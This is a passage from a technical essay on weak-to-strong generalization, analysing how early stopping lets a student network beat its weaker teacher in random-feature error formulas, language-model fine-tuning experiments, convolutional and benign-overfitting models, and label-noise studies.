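The earlier bound can give at best 5/3 for any target degree and any α. Its limit for very large teachers is 3/2, which the exponent of 1.49 also approaches in high fixed dimension.

The earlier bound, however, applies to the actual random teacher with high probability at finite sizes, and unlike the exponent of 1.49, it doesn't depend on Gaussian universality.

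One can also evaluate the formulas at fixed d. For a single-degree target, they make the variance smaller than L_TE² by a factor of about M/log² M, so the student's error should again approach L_TE². This suggests that 1.49 is an artefact of the proof, but the formulas are less well justified at fixed d, because the usual argument for Gaussian behaviour relies on each feature combining many nearly independent coordinates.

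### What the formulas assume

The theorems above are rigorous statements about the formulas. Applying them to actual ReLU networks requires assuming, as Oliveira and Paquette state explicitly, that the ratio of each true error to its formula tends to 1 as d grows. This assumption combines two approximations, Gaussian universality, which the derivation needs because it integrates by parts, and the concentration of a random Gaussian model's errors around the formulas.

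The approximation has to be accurate relative to the size of the student's error. With M = d³ and a quadratic target, that error is of order 1/d², so a formula that was off by 1/d would be useless even though the discrepancy vanishes as d grows.

Related theorems come close. Hu and Lu (2023) proved a form of universality for random-feature models in which the number of examples, the number of features and the input dimension grow in proportion. Defilippis and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, a deterministic equivalent for one round of random-feature ridge regression is accurate in relative terms. With unlimited data, it agrees with the teacher formula. For two rounds, the closest result is the ridge-regression formula of Wu and colleagues. They bound its absolute gap, which gives relative accuracy only when the gap is small compared with the student's error.

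No published theorem covers the two-stage gradient-flow student in this setting. Oliveira and Paquette regard the missing step as technical and think it would teach nothing new about learning. They may well be right, but the student's formula is the one with correlated projections, so it needs numerical checks more than the teacher's does.

They made these checks for a quadratic target with M = d³, at d = 8, 16 and 28, which means teachers with 512, 4,096 and 21,952 units. They drew 32 random teachers at each of the two smaller dimensions and 8 at the largest. All the averages over inputs have closed forms for ReLU units on the sphere, so the draw of the first layer was the only source of randomness. At the theorem's stopping time, the formula for the student's error was below the simulated mean by

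- 15% at d = 8,
- 4% at d = 16,
- and 1% at d = 28.

The 95% confidence intervals for the means extend 9%, 3% and 5% to either side, so the gap at d = 28 is within sampling error. The ratio L_ST/L_TE² is a sharper test because it largely cancels the variation between teachers. At d = 28 the simulations gave 1.067 (interval 1.065 to 1.069), and the formulas give 1.066. According to the formulas, nearly all of the excess over 1 is variance.

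This is strong evidence that the formulas are accurate for one target degree and one value of α, even at moderate dimensions. It is weaker evidence for the limiting behaviour, because at d = 28 the formulas give a teacher error of 0.0019, about a quarter below the limiting value of 0.071/d.

For the largest ReLU teacher in the simulations of Medvedev and colleagues, which has 256 units, the formulas give a best student error of about 0.0018. This is close to the value on the curve fitted to the simulated errors, and about 1.6 times L_TE². At this size, a student that has learned the linear target has also learned over a tenth of the teacher's quadratic part, which is probably why the fitted exponent was 1.85 rather than 2.

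The formulas also assume an infinitely wide student. The checks at d = 8, 16 and 28 do not test this assumption because they used the exact equations for an infinitely wide student. Oliveira and Paquette note that the same methods could handle a student of finite width.

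## How the best stopping time depends on the target

The quadratic gain for ReLU networks requires the student to stop soon after it has learned harmonics of the target's degree. Oliveira and Paquette also analyze other stopping times and targets that mix several degrees. Like the quadratic theorem, these results apply to the error formulas rather than to actual networks.

### Training time in degrees

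Harmonics of degree ℓ have an eigenvalue σ_ℓ² of order d^(−ℓ−1), so the student needs a time of order d^(ℓ+1) to learn them. With d = 28, the student learns quadratic harmonics 46 times more slowly than linear ones, degree-4 harmonics 961 times more slowly than quadratic ones, and degree-6 harmonics 121 times more slowly than degree-4 ones.

Because the gaps are so large, the highest degree γ that the student has learned is a convenient measure of training time. For a teacher with M = d^α units and a target of degree ℓ0 < α, Oliveira and Paquette set

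T_γ = (2α − ℓ0) · log d / σ_γ².

At this time the student has learned all but a fraction d^−(2α−ℓ0) of the teacher's degree-γ part, and only a fraction of order log d/d² of the next even degree. Setting γ = ℓ0 gives the stopping time of the quadratic theorem, up to constants inside the logarithm.

### Five regions for a target of one degree

| Teacher and stopping degree | Order of the student's error | Compared with the teacher |
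|---|---|---|
| α ≤ ℓ0, any γ | 1 | no gain, since the teacher's error is also of order 1 |
| α > ℓ0, γ < ℓ0 | 1 | worse than the teacher |
| α > ℓ0, ℓ0 ≤ γ ≤ (α + ℓ0)/2 | d^(−2(α−ℓ0)) | quadratic gain |
| α > ℓ0, (α + ℓ0)/2 < γ < α | d^(−(α−ℓ0)−2(α−γ)) | gain with an exponent between 1 and 2 |
| α > ℓ0, γ ≥ α | d^(−(α−ℓ0)) | no gain beyond a constant factor |

In the top row, the teacher is too small to learn the target, so its labels contain too little signal for any stopping time to help. In the second row, the labels are good, but training stops before the student has learned the target's degree.

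The other three rows depend on how much spill the student has copied. A degree k below α has about d^k harmonics, and the teacher misses a share of about d^(k−α) of each, so their spill weights s_k(1 − s_k) add up to about d^(2k−α). The weights over all degrees add up to about d^α, so degree k carries a fraction of about d^(−2(α−k)) of the spill.

By T_γ the student has copied all the spill up to degree γ, a fraction d^(−2(α−γ)) of the total. It has also begun to learn the degrees above γ, but they add at most a factor of log² d. The variance is L_TE times this fraction, while the squared bias stays at L_TE², or d^(−2(α−ℓ0)). The two are equal when γ is halfway between ℓ0 and α. Beyond that point the variance dominates, and the student's error is L_TE^ρ with

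ρ = (3α − ℓ0 − 2γ)/(α − ℓ0) = 1 + 2(α − γ)/(α − ℓ0).

The exponent falls linearly from 2 at the halfway point to 1 at γ = α, where the student has learned the degrees that contain most of the spill.

For example, a teacher with d⁵ units has an error of order d^(−3) on a quadratic target. The halfway point is 3.5, which gives these results:

- γ = 1: the student has learned only linear functions, and its error is of order 1.
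- γ = 2: the error is of order d^(−6), the square of the teacher's.
- γ = 4: the error is of order d^(−5), so the exponent is 5/3.
- γ = 6: the error is of order d^(−3), like the teacher's.

Medvedev and colleagues proved a bound for actual random teachers, but it is already weaker at γ = 2 and guarantees no gain at γ = 4. Oliveira and Paquette calculate that it guarantees no gain once γ reaches α/2.

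Oliveira and Paquette's simulations use a quadratic target and d³ units, which puts the halfway point at 2.5 and the edge at 3. No harmonic degree lies between them, so the simulations don't test the intermediate exponents, which are supported only by the formulas.

### How wide the useful window is

The table shows how the error changes between the harmonic stopping times in the same simulated setting, with d = 28 and M = 28³. Its values are calculated from the formulas, with time in units of 1/σ_2², the time scale on which the student learns quadratic functions. The teacher's error is 0.0019.

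| Stopping time | Student's error | Student's error divided by the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 73 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.0000078 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 0.0000037 | 0.002 |
| 70 | 0.0000073 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.00032 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.00076 | 0.41 |
| ∞ | 0.0019 | 1 |

The theorem's stopping time is 13.3 in these units. Any stopping time between about 7 and 70 gives an error at most twice the best, so stopping five times too late does little harm. Stopping too early does much more. At a quarter of the theorem's time, the student is only about as good as its teacher, and at a tenth, it is far worse.

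For large d, the natural unit of time is 1/ν, where ν is the eigenvalue at the teacher's capacity edge. By time t the student has copied at most a fraction of order (νt)² of the spill. Since L_TE is about ν/σ_ℓ0², the student learns the target on a time scale of L_TE/ν. Up to constants, three times then mark out the window:

- The student overtakes its teacher at about L_TE · log(1/L_TE)/ν.
- The gain remains quadratic until at least √L_TE/ν.
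- Some gain remains until about 1/ν.

The quadratic part of the window therefore spans a factor of at least about 1/√L_TE, ignoring the logarithm, and the whole window spans a factor of about 1/L_TE. T can therefore be chosen less precisely when the teacher is more accurate. The window can last longer if the network has no harmonic degree near the capacity edge, as in the d³ example.

### Targets with several degrees

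When the target combines harmonics of several degrees, with ℓ0 the highest, each network's error in the formulas is the average of its errors on the components, weighted by each component's share of the target's energy. The student still has only one stopping time for all the components.

Suppose that the teacher can learn every component (α > ℓ0) and the student stops after the highest degree but before the edge (ℓ0 ≤ γ < α). On a component of degree k, the teacher misses a share of about d^(k−α). The student's squared bias there is smaller than the teacher's error by the same factor, which is at most d^(−(α−ℓ0)). Its variance is smaller than the teacher's error by the fraction of spill it has copied, d^(−2(α−γ)). Every mixture therefore satisfies, up to logarithms,

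L_ST ≤ C · max(d^(−(α−ℓ0)), d^(−2(α−γ))) · L_TE.

The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by a power of d, whatever the proportions of the mixture. Oliveira and Paquette state this guarantee with only the factor d^(−(α−ℓ0)), which is too strong when training stops late. For a quadratic target, d⁵ units and γ = 4, it would give d^(−6), but their theorem for single-degree targets gives d^(−5). Correcting the factor changes the size of the guaranteed gain when γ is above (α + ℓ0)/2, but a gain is still guaranteed.

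If the student stops before the highest degree, it has barely begun to learn the components above γ. Their combined energy, E_{>γ}, is then part of its error:

L_ST ≈ E_{>γ} + terms much smaller than L_TE, for γ < α.

The student beats its teacher by more than a constant factor exactly when E_{>γ} is negligible compared with L_TE. This condition also applies to teachers that are too small for some components, as long as γ is below α. Once γ reaches α, no mixture gives more than a constant-factor gain.

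### A component that the teacher cannot learn

A student can gain almost nothing over its teacher even when the teacher's error vanishes. Suppose M = d³ and the target is a quadratic harmonic plus a small degree-4 harmonic with energy c/d. The teacher learns the quadratic part with an error of about 0.071/d. It misses nearly all of the degree-4 part, which lies beyond its edge, so its total error is about (0.071 + c)/d.

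At T_2 the student has removed almost all of the error on the quadratic part, but the teacher's labels contain almost none of the degree-4 signal. The student's error is therefore at least about c/d at every stopping time. With c = 0.071, the best student has half of its teacher's error, however large d is.

Whether a component beyond the teacher's capacity rules out more than a constant-factor gain depends on the component's size. Oliveira and Paquette write in their conclusion that such a component does rule it out, but their own condition is less strict. If the degree-4 energy is d^(−3/2) instead of c/d, the teacher's error is still of order 1/d, while the student that stops at T_2 has an error of order d^(−3/2), so the gain is more than a constant factor.

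### Two components that need different times

With M = d⁵ units, the teacher can learn both the degree-2 and degree-4 parts of the target. For a target with only one of these parts, some stopping time gives a quadratic gain. Now suppose the target has both, and the degree-4 part has energy B·d^(−5) for some constant B. The teacher's error is then C·d^(−3) with C ≈ 0.029, and nearly all of it comes from the degree-2 part.

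To learn the degree-4 signal, the student must train for a time of order 1/σ_4². By then it also copies the degree-4 part of the spill, which the teacher produced while fitting the quadratic part. Write x = σ_4²t for the time on this scale. Around x = 1, the student's error is approximately

d^(−5) · [B·e^(−2x) + A·(1 − e^(−x))²], with A = C²/24.

The first term is signal that the student has not learned yet, and the second is spill that it has copied. Stopping early leaves the first term at full size, and stopping late leaves the second at full size, so no stopping time makes both small. The minimum of their sum over x is d^(−5) · AB/(A + B).

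In the case B = A, which Oliveira and Paquette illustrate, the best time is x = log 2, when the student has learned half of the degree-4 signal. Even at this time, the error is only a factor of two below what either T_2 or T_4 would give. It is of order d^(−5), or L_TE^(5/3), whereas a quadratic gain would require d^(−6). Numerical evaluation of the formulas agrees with this minimum to within 0.1% at the largest dimension they plot. This checks the algebra, but nobody has simulated random teachers on these mixtures.

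The energy of the degree-4 part determines how much timing matters. The same formulas give the following orders of magnitude for a teacher with d⁵ units:

| Energy of the degree-4 part | Teacher's error | Student at T_2 | Student at T_4 | Best exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | d^(−1) | 1 | d^(−2) | 2 |
| d^(−2) | d^(−3) | d^(−2) | d^(−4) | 4/3 |
| d^(−4) | d^(−3) | d^(−4) | d^(−5) | 5/3 |
| d^(−5) | d^(−3) | d^(−5) | d^(−5) | 5/3 |
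| d^(−6) | d^(−3) | d^(−6) | d^(−5) | 2 |

When the energy is d^(−2), no stopping time gives a quadratic gain. Such a gain requires the teacher to miss similar shares of the quadratic and degree-4 parts, but it misses d^(−3) of the quadratic part and d^(−1) of the degree-4 part. The student should clearly stop at T_4, since stopping at T_2 would make it worse than its teacher. Even at T_4, its error cannot fall below d^(−4), because that much signal is absent from the labels.

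### Choosing a time without true labels

The formula for the best time depends on the target's degree and the teacher's error, neither of which can be observed directly when running gradient flow on weak labels. The student's fit to those labels keeps improving even after the best time, as the student starts to copy spill. Medvedev and colleagues could find the best time in their simulations only because they knew the true target.

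The weak labels do contain some of this information. Since ‖f_teacher‖² = 1 − L_TE, anyone who knows the target's mean square can calculate the teacher's error from its outputs. They can also find the target's degree by splitting those outputs by degree, if the target has only one degree and the teacher is accurate.

The student's training curve also helps show when to stop. In the d = 28 example, the mean squared difference between student and teacher is 0.0043 at time 3, stays at about 0.0018 from time 7 to time 70, and falls to 0.0012 by time 1,000. The flat stretch coincides with the useful window because the student has finished learning the target's degree and has hardly begun the next. The difference there is close to L_TE, as expected if only spill is left to learn. A much higher flat stretch would mean that the student still lacks part of the signal, as it would at T_2 in the second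 row of the table above.

This check fails for small components. In the d⁵ example with B = A, the degree-4 part of the teacher's output is half signal and half spill. Early stopping treats all degree-4 harmonics alike, so it cannot keep the signal while suppressing the spill. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a more flexible method, ridge regression with a different penalty for each direction, and prove that a student whose penalties match the target better can outperform its teacher. Such penalties could in principle separate the signal from the spill within degree 4, but choosing them requires even more knowledge of the target than choosing T does.

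A cruder rule is to stop the student at a small fixed fraction of 1/ν, a time that depends only on the kernel and the teacher's width. The rule assumes that the teacher can learn the whole target, but it needs no other information about the target. In the d = 28 example, a tenth of 1/ν is about 54 time units, and the student's error then is about 0.3% of the teacher's, compared with 0.2% at the best time. The rule works here because the teacher is accurate, so the student learns the target long before this point. With a poor teacher, a tenth of 1/ν can come before the student has learned the signal. The assumption fails if the target has a component beyond the teacher's edge, and this may not be detectable from the weak labels.

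The stopping time depends on the target in other models too. In Oh and colleagues' theorem for convolutional networks, the early-stopping time also depends on the strength of the signal and the mix of examples in the data. A small set of true labels would be enough to choose the stopping time in either model, but weak-to-strong training is motivated by situations where reliable true labels are scarce.

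## Does early stopping do the same in trained networks?

In random-feature networks, the student's gain depends entirely on early stopping. Unlike such a student, a fine-tuned language model has a limited number of weak labels and changes its features during training. Its accuracy often rises and then falls in the same way, but some trained networks beat their teachers without early stopping.

### Language models trained on weak labels

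Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy on true labels throughout fine-tuning. On the task of predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, a student only slightly stronger than its teacher typically kept improving until the end, so early stopping would not have helped. A much stronger student often improved at first, then started getting worse well before finishing its first pass through the training set.

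The student lost accuracy before it had seen any example twice, so repeated passes over the same examples cannot have caused the loss. This suggests that it was copying its teacher rather than memorising examples. It probably learned patterns in the teacher's mistakes that carry over to new inputs, as a random-feature student does when it picks up the spill.

On the 22 language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy on true labels was highest raised PGR about 15 percentage points above its value at the end of training. Using weak labels to choose the stopping time raised it by only about 5 points, a third of the possible benefit. In the preference task, stopping by true labels improved PGR by around 5 points. Burns and colleagues call stopping by true labels "cheating", and they warn that picking the best of many noisy measurements may slightly overstate the benefit.

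Early stopping matters less here than in the random-feature theory, since GPT-4 made most of its gains on the benchmarks without it. But the students trained for only a few epochs, or passes through the data, so even at the end of training they may have been far from the limit the theory describes.

Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably more agreement, which is possible only if the student repeats some errors. Larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them and did not stop early. In tests with artificial teachers, students gained more when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate. This fits the random-feature explanation, in which a student gains because it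 learns its teacher's errors slowly.

Changing the loss can provide part of the benefit of early stopping. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. For students much stronger than their teachers, this term reduced the advantage of stopping by true labels over stopping by weak labels from 15 points to roughly 5.

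Few later experiments have varied the length of training. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using the GPT-2 and Pythia families of small open language models. The task was to pick the more harmless of two answers, with 4,000 examples each for the teacher, the student and testing. The smallest model in each family taught three larger ones. As the number of epochs rose, the larger students generally lost accuracy and moved towards their teachers. The largest GPT-2 model fell below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%.

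Copying alone can't explain that last result, since a perfect copy would be exactly as accurate as its teacher. These students saw the same 4,000 examples many times, so memorisation may also have lowered their accuracy. The experiment therefore supports early stopping but is weaker evidence for the random-feature mechanism than a decline within a single epoch.

Longer training lowered the students' accuracy, but it also lowered their calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its actual accuracy. The small teachers were well calibrated, and the students moved towards them in this respect too. Anyone who needs reliable confidence estimates might therefore not want to stop at peak accuracy.

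Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran a much larger experiment. They took 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, and trained a linear layer on top of each for a single epoch on weak labels, to reduce overfitting. Students from the earliest checkpoints did not beat their teachers, but later ones did. The experiment gives evidence about how much pretraining a student needs, but it can't show whether a shorter or longer run on weak labels would have been better.

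Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report that strong models also overfit wrong weak labels on two mathematics benchmarks. They improve both the labels and the questions, because discarding examples with wrong labels can leave the student with worse questions. This method raised PGR to as high as 100% for some models. Early stopping is therefore only one way to limit copying, and it may not be the most effective.

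### Students that learn their own features

A random-feature network trains only its output weights. Oh and colleagues study the reverse, a two-layer convolutional ReLU student that trains only its first layer. Each input has three patches, two with signals that depend on the label and one with random noise. Signals are either easy or hard. A hard signal can appear with either sign, so its contributions cancel in the linear teacher, which correctly classifies only half of the inputs with two hard signals. The ReLU student can use a separate group of filters for each sign.

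The student can learn the hard signals because some inputs contain both a hard signal and an easy one. The teacher labels these inputs correctly by relying on the easy signal, so the student gets correct labels for inputs that contain the hard signal. The student therefore learns to use a signal that its teacher cannot use, whereas a random-feature student can only refine what its teacher has learned.

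In the simulations, 40% of inputs had two easy signals, 30% had two hard ones and 30% had one of each. The teacher was right on about 85% of inputs, as expected if it guesses on the 30% with two hard signals. Oh and colleagues then trained students on different numbers of weak labels:

| Weak labels | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | Student fits every weak label, with test accuracy close to the teacher's |
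| 2,000 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | Test accuracy exceeds the teacher's |
| 20,000 | Test accuracy is nearly perfect, while training accuracy is close to the teacher's 85% | Training accuracy rises and test accuracy falls |

Early stopping clearly matters only in the last row. With few labels, the student fits them mainly by memorising the noise patches, and Oh and colleagues prove that its final error depends on the quantity

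n · p² · ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴ d),

where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of inputs with one signal of each kind, ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signal, σ² the noise variance per coordinate and d the dimension of a patch. If this quantity is above some constant, the student generalises well despite having fitted the noise, which researchers call benign overfitting. If it is below a smaller constant, the student keeps making errors on inputs with two hard signals. It is about 0.5 for the simulation with 75 labels and 13.5 for the one with 2,000. The guarantees hold at every time from the point where the student has fitted its labels up to a very distant limit, so they don't require a well-chosen stopping time.

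With many labels, the student learns the signals before it memorises the noise. The theorem gives an early stopping time at which the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those that the teacher labelled wrongly. This explains the training accuracy in the last row, because a student that is always right matches only the 85% of weak labels that are correct.

Oh and colleagues explain the later decline informally, without a proof. In the simulated mixture, a hard signal appears next to a correct label about twice as often as next to a wrong one, so the student initially learns the signal's correct meaning. But the loss puts little weight on examples the student already fits. Once the student has fitted the correct labels, the wrong ones dominate its updates, and it starts to unlearn the hard signals. In random-feature networks, the decline instead happens because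 the student keeps learning slow directions.

The simulations illustrate the theorems but don't test them. Even with its unspecified constant set to 1, the condition for the data-scarce regime allows at most about 114 labels at these settings, so the run with 2,000 is outside it. Evidence from images is also modest. Oh and colleagues trained every student for 300 epochs on a modified version of the MNIST handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. So more data may reduce the gain from full training, perhaps because a student with more labels can copy its teacher more closely, but accuracies varied by 1 to 4 points between runs.

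The 2026 paper by Yao and colleagues includes a simpler model of a pretrained student, in which the student and teacher are each a single vector of length 1. Each one's output is the same nonlinear function applied to the dot product of its vector with the input. In simulations with 2,000 training steps, a student that started close to the true vector quickly became better than its teacher, and then its error slowly rose back towards the teacher's. A student that started far from the true vector never beat its teacher. The accompanying theorem gives an upper bound on the error that falls throughout training, so it covers the improvement but not the later rise in error.

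In this model, the student's starting point plays the same role as the eigenvalues in random-feature networks. The teacher's vector fits the weak labels perfectly, so the student moves towards it over long training. A well-pretrained student starts near the true vector and can pass even closer to it on the way to the teacher's.

Training the first layer can also make a model lose features it needs for other tasks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a pretrained two-layer student whose units form groups, one for each of several tasks. The weak teacher specialises in one task. For that task, the student starts with a low-dimensional subspace that contains the relevant direction, but not with the direction itself. It learns the direction by training on the teacher's outputs for inputs concentrated in that subspace, which takes about s^(3/2) steps for an s-dimensional subspace,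 up to logarithmic factors.

The analysis also shows that the units for the other tasks are still close to their original directions when training ends. This result requires that these units overlap little with the target task's subspace and that the other tasks have enough units relative to their importance. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presents it as a theoretical justification for early stopping.

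I think that claim is too strong. The proof shows that the student still has its other features after a particular number of steps, but not that further training would destroy them. The same work proves that ordinary fine-tuning on the true target can erase features similar to the target's. But that comparison also changes the inputs and how the student uses the labels, so we can't attribute the different outcome to stopping time alone.

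### Gains after fitting every weak label

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can fit its weak labels exactly and still be far more accurate than its teacher. The teacher is a linear classifier trained on a small number of true labels, and its accuracy approaches random guessing as the problem grows. The student is a linear classifier with features in which the true direction stands out more clearly. It could represent the teacher exactly, yet with enough weak labels its accuracy approaches 100%. With too few, its accuracy also approaches random guessing.

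The student uses minimum-norm interpolation, meaning it picks the smallest weights that reproduce every training label. Gradient descent on the squared loss reaches the same solution if it starts from zero and runs to convergence, so the student corresponds to training without early stopping.

A simplified setup shows why this works. Suppose the true label is the sign of one input coordinate with variance 10,000, and there are 100 million other coordinates with variance 1. The teacher's output has a correlation of only 0.1 with the true coordinate and is otherwise a mixture of the other coordinates, so its labels are right about 53% of the time. The student receives 10,000 of these labels.

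Choosing the smallest weights favours the coordinate with the largest variance, because a small weight there has a large effect on the output. After rescaling that coordinate to variance 1, the student's coefficient on it is about 0.04. The student also puts tiny weights on the other 100 million coordinates to match each label exactly. On a new input, these add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The high-variance coordinate's contribution is about four times larger, so the student gets about 92% of new inputs right.

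Training to the end doesn't turn this student into a copy of its teacher, because the labels are finite. Ten thousand labels in a space of 100 million dimensions barely constrain the student's behaviour on other inputs, and they are far too few to determine the teacher's particular mixture. If there were many more labels than dimensions, the student could fit them all only by reproducing the teacher, and its accuracy would drop back to about 53%. A shortage of labels, like a shortage of training time, therefore keeps the student from learning the many weak directions that make up most of the teacher's error.

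The choice of classification error as the measure of success also matters, as it did for the poor linear teacher with an accurate student. This student's squared error against the rescaled coordinate is about 0.92, hardly better than predicting zero everywhere.

Wu and Sahai also show that, in some regimes, a strong model trained directly on the teacher's few true labels does no better than chance. In those regimes, the large number of weak labels makes up for their poor quality. But the result assumes an idealised relationship between the two models' features, in which the teacher's strong directions are a subset of the student's and include the true direction.

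A ridge penalty can also replace early stopping, as it does for the student of Wu and colleagues. The penalty separates fast from slow directions less sharply than early stopping does. In the linear example with 200 teacher units and a teacher error of 0.20, the best penalty would reduce an infinitely wide student's error to about 0.053, compared with 0.040 for early stopping.

### Why random label noise is a different problem

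The usual argument for early stopping comes from training on partly random labels. Networks tend to learn the pattern most examples share before they memorise the exceptions, so test error often rises late in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, show that this does not always happen.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The training set had 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs and 1,400 cars with random labels. Networks with fixed features, and trained networks that were smaller or shallower, got worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks had their best test accuracy after they had memorised every car, so early stopping brought no visible benefit. The results were similar when they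 put random labels on some of the cats and dogs instead.

They then solved a simpler model exactly. In this model, a kernel method learns the sign of a linear function from a large number of high-dimensional examples, and a fraction ε of the labels is random. The kernel's linear part, with strength μ_1², learns the shared rule. Its higher-order part, with strength μ_⋆², acts almost like a separate adjustment at each training input, so the predictor can match a random label there with little effect on its predictions elsewhere.

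The ratio μ_⋆²/μ_1² determines whether early stopping helps. The formulas for the learning curves imply a threshold of

π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which is about 1.45 when 20% of the labels are random. There are three cases:

- Below the threshold, the linear part has to absorb too much of the noise, so test error is lowest at a finite time.
- Above it, test error keeps improving until the predictor fits every label, but a different kernel would do better.
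- At the threshold, training to the end gives the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

The higher-order part works like a built-in ridge penalty on the linear part, and at the threshold this penalty has exactly the right size. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that this explains the deep networks, and they leave open how such networks might learn features with a similarly favourable balance.

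These results don't carry over directly to weak-to-strong training, because a teacher's mistakes depend on the input. A random label on one image carries no information about the label of another, so with enough data the noise averages out and the best fit has the right sign everywhere. A teacher's errors follow a fixed rule that also applies to new inputs, so with more data the student can learn that rule more precisely. Burns and colleagues draw the same distinction, describing errors in weak labels as much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Wu and Sahai require that their student be able to represent the teacher, which rules out independent label noise as an easy explanation for their result.

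The teacher's mistakes differ less from random noise when labels are scarce. For the student with 10,000 labels in 100 million dimensions, the two are nearly indistinguishable, and fitting the mistakes does little harm. A large, deep network might therefore not need early stopping when trained on a small set of weak labels, but still copy its teacher when trained on a large set. One could test this by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with labels from a small trained network instead of random ones, and varying the number of images.
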